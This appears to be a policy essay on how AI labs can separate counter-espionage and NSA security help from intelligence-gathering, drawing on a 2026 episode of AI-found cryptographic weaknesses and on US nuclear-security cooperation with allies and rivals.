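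Even vetting, which seems the most innocent of these practices, produces information that spies want. A security interview covers an employee's friends and relatives abroad. The lab asks about a former classmate who now works at a Chinese AI company because the classmate might put pressure on the employee, but the CIA might also want to recruit that classmate. A lab that gave the CIA all its interview notes would be helping to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, even though it had questioned only its own staff. Reporting one suspected spy to the FBI is different because it concerns a crime against the lab.

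Monitoring is also harder to classify when it extends to customers. Labs use software that pools security logs, detects sensitive files being sent out and flags unusual employee behavior. But a lab's systems also hold the questions customers ask its models, and many of those customers are foreign. The lab has to search some of this material to catch people who are copying its model. If it let an agency search the same material to find out what a foreign ministry was working on, it would be acting as an intelligence source.

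Labs that share threat reports mostly exchange internet addresses, malicious code and the behavior patterns of fake accounts, all of which help any defender. The September warning about distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*) was at least public, so the companies accused in it could read it too. Software flaws need more care, because if an attacker used a previously unknown flaw, a lab that told only the NSA would give the agency a new way into foreign networks. The lab can avoid this by telling the software's developer at the same time.

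### Warnings from inside a foreign network

Labs may soon receive more warnings from intelligence agencies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. An agency may be able to give a lab such a warning only because it broke into someone's systems, even though the lab itself did not.

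A lab would accomplish little by refusing an intelligence agency's warnings. The agency would go on spying, and the lab would be foolish to ignore a report that one of its employees worked for a foreign service. A better rule would let the lab accept information about its own security, such as a warning that a foreign group has stolen an employee's password, but not trade secrets, such as a description of the model that a Chinese company is training. A lab that asks the agency to find things out also takes on a different role, because it is helping to choose the agency's targets.

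Official American policy has long drawn a similar line. A directive President Obama issued in 2014 forbids the intelligence agencies to spy on foreign companies to give American ones a commercial advantage. Cohen, an adviser to Anthropic, now wants to remove this restriction. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs in October, Cohen argues that the agencies should collect foreign companies' commercial secrets and give them to the American firms that produce frontier technologies.

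Cohen argues that national security now depends on what private companies invent, and that the United States handicaps itself by abstaining from commercial espionage while China steals. The article cites a count of 224 cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. According to 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, the agencies would spy only on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only with designated frontier industries. The report also quotes Peter Chase, a former American diplomat, who warned that the proposal invites corruption because the government would have something valuable to give favored companies.

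The proposal would also remove most of the distinction between protecting a lab and spying for it. At present, a Chinese company has some reason to believe that whatever the CIA steals from it will not reach Anthropic's researchers. Under Cohen's plan, the CIA would steal material in order to give it to them. Any channel that carried warnings to a lab's security team could also carry a competitor's designs, and an outsider could not tell which was being sent.

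On September 8, the day of the distillation advisory, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that the United States was spying on China more broadly and that information held by Chinese AI companies could count as intelligence. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) called the remarks unusually blunt. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that they raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders.

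Cohen's article is one adviser's opinion, not Anthropic's policy, but it shows why former officials on boards are hard to classify. They collect nothing, and a lab needs their experience of how foreign services recruit people. But outsiders cannot see what these officials discuss with old colleagues, and will judge them partly by their public statements.

Anthropic has also reportedly sent engineers to the NSA, separately from its counter-espionage program. This contributes much more to an intelligence agency than any threat report does, and it would worry a rival even if the company's vetting and monitoring passed the test.

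### The rival cannot see the answers

The test has a serious weakness because the lab knows the answers and the rival does not. A lab would deny passing staff files to the CIA whether or not it had done so.

Reports about secret programs make any denial harder to believe. Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was planning to train spies who would pose as businesspeople. Six people familiar with the plan described it to the newspaper, but a Pentagon spokesman called the claims "simply not true". Chinese officials could become suspicious of American engineers visiting Beijing even without being sure that the plan exists.

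The NSA suspected that the Chinese government might be using Huawei, a private company, but could not tell from outside how close the two were, so it broke in to find out. American labs are now in the same position, and a Chinese agency with the same doubts about Anthropic or OpenAI has the same reason to break in. A lab that is vague about its government ties therefore gives foreign spies one more thing to look for.

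Spying can reassure the side that does it. Lindsay argued that the Cold War intelligence contest was costly but informative, since each side learned what the other cared about. China can probably get into an American lab if it tries hard enough, and its agents could then check whether the security team works for the CIA. A lab that reached SL5 would shut out those agents along with the thieves, so as a lab's security improves, it has to tell rivals more by other means.

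### What a lab could publish

A lab could disclose much of the information that distinguishes counter-espionage from intelligence-gathering without helping a thief. It could publish a rule limiting its security team to collecting information on its own premises and systems and from public sources. It could list the kinds of information it gives to each government agency, and how often. It could disclose its contracts with intelligence agencies, the number of its employees who work inside them, and whether the former officials on its boards still have paid government roles. It could also promise to refuse any foreign company's trade secrets, which would directly address Cohen's proposal.

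The lab should keep some details of its counter-espionage secret, such as what behavior triggers an alert, whom it is investigating and which employees can access the weights. Knowing these details would not help a rival government judge the lab's intentions.

A lab's statement that it is independent of the spy agencies is stronger evidence if the lab risks punishment for lying. Suppose a rival thinks the lab is equally likely to be independent or secretly helping the agencies, and that an independent lab would publish the statement 90 percent of the time. If a lab that was secretly helping would publish it 60 percent of the time, because it risks nothing by lying, the statement raises the rival's confidence that the lab is independent only from 50 to 60 percent. If the risk of punishment means that a lab that was secretly helping would publish it only 20 percent of the time, the statement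 raises the rival's confidence to 82 percent.

Investors can sue a company over false statements in its securities filings if those statements mattered to them. Anthropic has been a public company since November and already describes foreign spies in its filings, so it could also describe its dealings with American spies there. Leaks add to the risk of making false statements, as the Snowden documents showed.

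Reporting software flaws would be stronger evidence still. Buchanan recommended that states disclose unknown flaws so that developers can fix them, because a state gives up a means of attack each time it discloses one. A lab could likewise report every flaw its security team finds to the developers and publish the date of each report. A rival could install the fixes on its own machines, so it would not have to take the lab's word for this.

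Some gaps would remain. The government can forbid a company to reveal certain demands for information, and an employee could help an agency without the lab's knowledge. A lab also cannot promise how the NSA will use the evidence it receives, as long as the NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

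## Separating the NSA's defensive help from its offensive missions

After Edward Snowden began leaking NSA documents in June 2013, President Obama asked five advisers to review how the United States spied. Their December report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended limiting the NSA to foreign intelligence and turning its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency of the Defense Department.

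The advisers worried that NSA hackers who had found a way into a device would not want anyone to fix the flaw. They also expected offense to get more attention inside the agency, because senior officials see the results of a successful break-in abroad but rarely notice an attack that a defender prevented. They found that many experts outside government doubted the NSA's commitment to defense, though private companies own most of the networks that need defending. The advisers accepted that people learn to protect systems by attacking them, but thought that attackers and defenders could keep sharing what they knew if they worked in separate agencies.

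### One agency, two missions

Obama did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead merged the defensive directorate with the one that collects foreign communications, after complaining of "walls of granite" between them. His successor, General Paul Nakasone, gave defense its own Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019 but did not restore the old separation, because he wanted defenders to get intelligence about foreign hackers faster. In September 2023 Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, announced an AI Security Center, whose work includes helping American companies protect their models from foreign thieves.

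The NSA's defensive and offensive missions have sometimes conflicted within a single project. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the American standard for civilian use. The NSA helped strengthen it against a method of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. The agency also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, which critics thought an organization with a large budget could find by trying every possibility.

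In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, published a random number generator the NSA had helped write. Anyone who knew a hidden relationship between two of its constants could predict its output and so read messages that relied on it. Documents from Snowden suggested the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Flaws in ordinary software create the same conflict. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting it. Other hackers built the tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals in May 2017. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA reported a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates and, for the first time, let Microsoft credit it publicly. The agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed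 more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. But that percentage doesn't measure how much harm the withheld flaws could do, and WannaCry spread through a single flaw that the agency had withheld.

### Access to unreleased models

The NSA's influence over AI labs grew quickly in 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. He had refused to sign an earlier version with a 90-day period because he thought it might slow American companies down. Taking part is voluntary, but Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs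 the think tank Abundance Institute, objected that developers who decline to take part still can't refuse the label.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running it on government computers, or receiving it to test classified networks. Putting the weights on government computers creates a second place to steal them from, and the lab may no longer be able to see how the agency uses them. Kosiba added that people would check the NSA's use of AI against surveillance law, but that law mainly protects Americans and people in the United States, so it does little to reassure a Chinese ministry.

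A separate directive in June required defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. The NSA, which judges how dangerous a model is, therefore also has orders to put such models to use. A high score on the hacking test is a warning to the NSA's defenders, but it also gives the agency's hackers a reason to use the model.

The White House briefly limited the NSA's own use of AI when its June export order against Anthropic cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5. According to a US official cited by Defense One, the agency's red teams, which attack American networks with permission in order to test them, lost the model because their right to use it came through Project Glasswing. These teams do defensive work, not spying, so the accident suggests that a lab can permit one of the NSA's missions without permitting the other, at least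 on paper.

The main civilian alternative is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It oversees a testing group with staff from several departments, including the NSA (*US to evaluate upcoming models*). Axios reported that CAISI was already testing Mythos in April. In June, the press reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and to have it work alongside the NSA.

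The move from CAISI's published reports to the NSA's classified test is a loss for rival governments, even if the NSA tests models better. They would learn only that an intelligence agency had examined an American model, whereas a published evaluation would give them some idea of what the model can do.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its testing framework by October, and calls the framework a de facto licensing system even though the June order forbids mandatory licensing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares it to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them.

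### The cryptography episode of 2026

Most secure connections on the internet start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper listens. The two main kinds, RSA and elliptic curves, are safe only if certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. RSA, for example, depends on it being hard to find the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so cryptographers have prepared replacements based on other problems. They call these replacements post-quantum because they expect them to withstand quantum computers as well.

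Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic was still publishing some of its work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

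Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that all three companies then paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, citing two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every lab had complied.

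*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week in which the public learned of the problem. On November 30 Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On December 2 the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA did not say which cryptography was affected. Eight large technology companies backed the advice. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

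Outsiders tried to fill in the details. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him, along with a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

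On December 5, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

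A day later Reuters reported that the NSA had sent AI companies proposed rules. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, customers would find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

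Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, saying that deciding "who sees what when" was properly its job. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Reuters' other source said that some foreign cryptographers at the labs might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

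The NSA has previously asked to see cryptographic research before it was published. After a dispute over academic work in the late 1970s, a panel of university representatives agreed in 1981 that researchers could voluntarily send the agency their papers for comment. Authors were free to ignore its comments. A compulsory first look would go much further, because the labs would have to hand over working methods that they could not then publish.

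### Reasons to repair a weakness and reasons to keep it

The pause could have a defensive or an offensive motive. Labs at or just below SL3 are a poor place to keep a method for breaking encryption, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. Pausing the work until people had upgraded their encryption would protect everyone who relies on the old cryptography, including Chinese banks. But an agency that wanted to use the method on foreign messages would also ask the labs to stop, keep quiet and show it their results first.

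The NSA's advice to upgrade does not rule out the second explanation, because new cryptography protects only messages sent after people adopt it. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. The NSA collects such traffic too, and rules that Snowden leaked allowed it to keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful to its code-breakers. It can therefore sincerely urge everyone to upgrade and still benefit from knowing how to read the old messages it has stored.

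How long an agency can safely keep a weakness to itself depends mostly on how soon someone else will find it. Suppose a rival will find it after R months, users need M months to upgrade once they hear of it, and the agency waits d months before warning them. The agency's own country is then exposed for

exposure = d + M − R

months, or not at all if the result is negative. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027, so M is about 7 for them and probably higher for most organizations. If the rival is five years behind, the agency can exploit the weakness for 53 months before the delay costs its own side anything. If the rival is three months behind, its own side is exposed for four months even after an immediate warning, and each month of waiting adds another.

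AI has therefore probably pushed the NSA toward disclosure. Keeping such a weakness secret was a reasonable gamble when only a few mathematicians could find one. It is much less reasonable now that two companies have found weaknesses independently and a third country's models may be three months behind theirs. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which fits this reasoning. A rival can take some comfort from this incentive to disclose, since an agency is more likely to keep following its own interest than to keep a promise. But because the companies will not say when they made their discoveries, outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew before it warned anyone.

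Guaranteeing the NSA a first look at new weaknesses would reduce the pressure to disclose them, because the agency would learn of each one before NIST, software developers and foreign users, and could decide how long they had to wait. A lab under such a rule would be giving an intelligence agency information it could use abroad, so the lab's cryptography research would fail the test for a clearly protective program even if the researchers wanted only to find and fix weaknesses. The government could get much of the same protection against leaks by having labs report to NIST and the NSA on the same day.

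### Britain and France

Britain keeps its cyber defenders inside its electronic spy agency, GCHQ, but gives them a separate identity. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), founded in 2016, has its own chief executive and a London office that companies can visit, and it publishes most of its advice. In 2018, GCHQ explained how it decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. It starts by assuming it will report the flaw, and the NCSC's chief executive leads the committee that oversees the process. This gives the defensive side more formal weight than it has at the NSA, though GCHQ still makes the final decisions internally and in secret.

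Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts also had access to Mythos, but through a civilian body, the AI Security Institute. Going through a civilian institute could let a lab limit what intelligence agencies do with its model. It could also let the lab truthfully say that it deals only with civilians even though GCHQ has access to the model.

France separates the two missions more fully. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, founded in 2009, belongs to a secretariat under the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, answers to the defense minister. A 2018 French government review of cyber defense defended this arrangement partly because companies accept the state's help more easily from an agency that does not spy. The separation isn't complete. Officials from ANSSI, the spy services and the armed forces meet to coordinate their response to serious attacks,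 and French law allows state services to enter the computers from which such an attack comes.

ANSSI has its own cryptographers, and its engineers helped restore the television network TV5Monde after hackers took it off the air in 2015. So a defensive agency can be competent without belonging to a spy service. The comparison shows little else, because Britain and France differ in too many other ways, including Britain's very close ties to the NSA. There is also no good evidence that China trusts ANSSI more than the NCSC.

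### Three designs for an AI lab

A lab that wants expert help without supporting espionage could deal only with civilian agencies, rely on the NSA to keep its defensive work separate from its offensive missions, or accept the NSA's advice while giving it nothing in return.

| Design | What the lab gets | What the NSA's spies could learn | What a rival can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
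| Civilian agency only | Tests and advice from CAISI or CISA | Whatever the civilians pass on | Laws, budgets and published results | Too few skilled staff |
| Internal wall | Hands-on help from NSA defenders | Nothing, if the wall holds | Almost nothing | A new director can remove it |
| One-way advice | Standards, warnings and methods of testing | Only what the lab tells other defenders at the same time | The lab's own disclosures | The NSA will keep its best techniques to itself |

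The case against relying on civilians is mainly about skill. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to attack the best models in tests or handle a sudden encryption crisis. The administration has also spent the past year reducing CISA's capacity. These facts describe American budgets, however, and not a limit on what civilians can do. Britain's AI Security Institute is a civilian body, and it ran some of the most useful outside tests of Mythos. The cryptography episode also counts against the idea that labs always have to learn from spies, because this time the labs were informing the NSA. (The NSA may have known of the weaknesses already, and would hardly have said so.)

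Putting a civilian agency in charge does not by itself separate the NSA's defensive help from its offensive missions. NIST, a civilian agency, published the 2006 generator, but the NSA had shaped it, and many users later felt that NIST had misled them. CAISI's testing group also includes the NSA. A lab that chose this design would need to know which of its test results the civilian agency shares, and with whom.

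An internal wall between the NSA's attackers and defenders would preserve more of the benefit of having both in one agency. NSA staff who know how Chinese hackers work could help a lab directly, under a rule that kept the lab's secrets from colleagues who break into foreign networks. Congress could write the rule into law and have an inspector general check compliance. An American lab might reasonably trust this arrangement, but a Chinese official could not see the wall or the inspector's classified reports. The official would notice that one director runs both sides and that Rogers removed the previous walls in a reorganization.

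That distrust also makes the NSA's defensive work less effective. The agency's December advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography was probably sound, but anyone who remembers the 2006 generator has reason to hesitate. ANSSI has advised users to run an old cipher and a new one together during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA has not required this. In 2025 a Chinese institute invited proposals for the country's own post-quantum standards. If China had trusted the American ones, it might have been able to upgrade sooner.

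The NSA already gives simple forms of one-way advice. It publishes designs for protecting secret traffic with two independent layers of commercial encryption, the same idea behind the two devices in the SL5 draft. A lab can follow these designs without contacting the agency. The December 2 warning was also one-way advice, and a Chinese hospital could act on it as easily as an American one. The agency could go further and teach its testing methods to CAISI or a private firm, which would attack the lab's network and leave the results with the lab.

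Those tests would be worse than the NSA's own. The agency would hold back its most valuable techniques, partly because a spy at the lab could steal them and partly because a lab that learned of a flaw would want it fixed everywhere. The lab would therefore still be unsure whether it had reached SL5. An outside observer would be just as unsure, but would have less reason to think the lab was working for the NSA.

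A lab that discovers a weakness in widely used cryptography cannot keep to one-way advice, because someone has to coordinate the fix and the NSA also protects systems that rely on that cryptography. The lab could still tell NIST, the NSA and the main affected developers at the same time, as with software flaws.

One-way advice seems the best choice for protecting model weights. A lab can adopt it without waiting for Congress to reorganize the NSA, and can publish the rule so that others can hold the lab to it. The lab may not have a choice about cryptography research. If the NSA's proposed first look becomes compulsory, every American lab doing such research will have to report to the country's code-breakers first, even if it carefully keeps the rest of its security separate.

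## Sharing protection techniques with rivals, from nuclear weapons to AI models

When the NSA told American networks in December 2026 to replace their old encryption, Chinese banks could follow the same advice. That benefit was accidental, but the United States has also deliberately helped rivals protect their nuclear weapons, because a stolen bomb or an unauthorized launch could kill Americans no matter who owned the weapon. A leading AI lab, or its government, might have a similar reason to help a rival guard its model weights.

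### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone from setting it off without a code, in effect by leaving a gap in the firing circuit. The earliest PALs were fairly simple combination locks. Engineers put later ones deep inside the weapon, where a thief cannot easily get around them, and made them disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten guesses, a thief who knows nothing about the code has a one in 100,000 chance of opening it.

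The United States developed the locks because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or a mentally ill soldier might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, June 1962), he ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

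A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could also have started a war, so Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), in a public speech in Michigan, partly for a Soviet audience. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

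From the early 1970s, American scientists helped France, an ally, with its nuclear warheads. French scientists described their work, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. This method, known as "negative guidance" or "twenty questions", let the Americans help without formally handing over designs.

Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 and brought back to Washington a Chinese request for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Energy Department officials refused because they thought the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew considered this very short-sighted. The legal argument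 looks weak, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and it recognizes China as a nuclear power. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, suspected by 1994 that China might have obtained help with locks from Russia instead.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the same question arose about Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had not shared PALs. Some American officials feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same concern had led the Clinton administration to refuse China the technology in the early 1990s. Pakistani officials worried that an American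 lock might contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off.

### Guarding nuclear material in Russia

A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't stop someone from stealing uranium or plutonium and building a new bomb. Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) is a set of measures against such theft. Protection means fences, guards and strong doors. Control includes badges that limit who can enter a storeroom and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Accounting means measuring the material and recording where it is, so that an inventory reveals a loss even if nobody saw the thief.

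The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Russia with huge stocks of this material and little money to guard them. In 2013, Russia was still estimated to hold at least 617,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kilograms of plutonium. A bomb can take as little as 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, so these stocks would have been enough for nearly 40,000 bombs if all the uranium were weapon-grade.

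Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, and American and Russian scientists soon began working together directly. The Energy Department turned the work on nuclear material into a formal program in 1995. Over two decades it spent more than $1 billion on dozens of Russian sites, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Specialists from American laboratories visited the sites, looked for weaknesses, and arranged for new fences, cameras and measuring equipment. They also trained Russian staff and helped write national regulations.

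By 2010 the program was working at 25 sites, seven of them in the Russian weapons complex. Russia kept the Americans out of major facilities in three closed cities that produced material for weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared two sets of ratings of how well the 25 sites could maintain their security without American help. Between the set GAO reported in 2010 and the last set, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and low ratings fell by about half. The auditors could not determine how much of the planned work the program had finished overall because the records were incomplete.

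In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all of this cooperation. The sanctions may only have hastened the end, since Russia had already given notice in 2013 that it considered the work at its own facilities essentially complete, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. The Energy Department disagreed. It had expected to pay for further upgrades at eight sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015).

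American specialists also could no longer visit the Russian sites, so nearly everything GAO learned about security there dated from 2014 or earlier. The outside experts it interviewed thought that Russia had probably maintained its defenses against intruders but was unlikely to be doing enough to prevent theft by its own staff. Fences still work after the people who paid for them leave, but protection against insiders depends more on habits, which managers can let lapse.

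### The exchange with China

Hecker wanted a similar program with China. On a first visit in 1994, he found safety and security practices at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing lax or nonexistent. Chinese weapons scientists were eager to work with Los Alamos, though they were more interested in basic science than in guarding nuclear material. That July, a State Department official asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts (Prindle 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*).

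American officials at first limited the exchange to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and had six government bodies supervise it. Hecker thought this bureaucracy made Los Alamos lose the close ties it had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. The program still held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how a complete system for protecting nuclear material would work.

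By then, Congress was investigating whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A House committee led by Christopher Cox widened the inquiry to include spying at the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report, released publicly in May 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. The political uproar ended the exchange. American officials discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories altogether.

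According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained secret weapons information by spying and that this had probably accelerated its program. But a panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also wanted the government to weigh the benefits of contact between the laboratories before ending it.

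It is much less clear that the exchange helped the spies. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* replies that elaborate controls governed the contacts from the beginning. The dates support this defense, because the informant who revealed what China knew about an American submarine warhead approached the CIA in 1995, before the joint workshops began in 1996. But earlier visits could have been a source, as Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since the 1970s.

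Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter from the American government saying that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in Washington would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their program. Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 a joint training center for nuclear security opened near Beijing. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which works to prevent nuclear attacks and accidents, rivalry has since derailed official contact on civilian nuclear security too, though experts from both countries met at the center in July 2026.

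Both countries learned things from these contacts that went beyond the official subjects. Hecker writes that three of the five Americans who toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what such visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Hecker believes the Chinese visitors cared more about how American laboratories trained people and organized research than about particular secrets. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratories along similar lines.

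### When a general idea is enough

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). A government has to want to help its rival, but Ding argues that the technology also matters. If a protective technique is simple, the giver can describe the general idea and the receiver can work out the rest. If it is complex, the receiver also needs know-how that experts acquire through practice and find hard to write down. The experts have to pass this on in person, and the two sides must trust each other enough to discuss real weaknesses without revealing secrets.

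The early PAL was simple enough to convey in a speech and some basic designs. By the time China and Pakistan asked about PALs, the American versions were so closely tied to the design of the weapon that explaining them meant explaining part of that design. Protecting nuclear material was also complex, because each site had different buildings, staff and weaknesses. The effort succeeded in Russia because American and Russian specialists worked together for years.

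Ding's argument explains what form help can take better than whether a government will offer any. In 1982 Chinese scientists trusted Agnew enough to let him walk through their test tunnels and take rock samples home, but Washington still refused to help with locks. Politics also ended the work with China in 1999 and with Russia in 2014, although many of the experts wanted to continue. Personal trust between experts seems necessary for complex help, but their governments can still refuse or end it.

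### Which techniques could an AI lab share?

Some protections for model weights, such as a limit on how fast data can leave a building, resemble the early PAL because they are simple enough for a competent engineer to build after hearing of them. A program to catch disloyal employees is more like MPC&A because it depends on judgment, training and the habits of a particular workplace.

A lab must also consider whether sharing a technique would weaken its own defenses. Cryptographers have a rule, named after the nineteenth-century Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A speed limit on data transfers meets this standard because a thief who knows the limit still has to wait. But if an alarm sounds when an employee copies more than a certain number of files, a thief who knows the number can avoid setting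 it off by copying fewer.

| Can the lab share it? | Examples | What would a rival still need? | Risk to the lab that shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is already public | Speed limits, sealed rooms, approval by two people | Money, engineers and, for some measures, suitable chips | Almost none |
| Yes, as principles | How to interview staff, investigate a suspected insider or run a mock attack | Practice, and probably advice from people who have done it | Moderate, since examples can reveal the lab's own methods |
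| No | Alarm settings, network plans, names of people with access, test results, unrepaired flaws | Nothing; it could use them at once to break in | High |

Many protection techniques fall in the top row, because the draft SL5 standard is public and a Chinese lab can read it as easily as an American one. Hardware is an exception. A Chinese lab can learn what security features an AI chip should have, but US export rules keep it from buying the best American chips, so it would need a Chinese manufacturer to build those features.

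Accounting, one of the three parts of MPC&A, works less well for model weights than for plutonium. A plutonium theft shows up as missing inventory, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so a lab can count its authorized copies and log who opens them without noticing a theft. Labs therefore have to rely more on protection and control than nuclear facilities do.

Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of technical AI safety work rivals could do together. They considered four risks: the work might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door. They judged two areas less risky than the rest. These were research on ways to verify claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and shared protocols,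 meaning written procedures and standards. Joint infrastructure and joint testing of models looked harder, because shared computers can be misused and tests can involve national secrets.

They include standards for protecting weights among the protocols. They think each lab's specific measures have to stay confidential, but that countries could still develop common frameworks, as they have for cryptography through international standards bodies. They also suggest joint research on cryptographic protection for large models, and on ways for an outsider to confirm a lab's security without seeing the weights, much as nuclear inspectors check a country's material.

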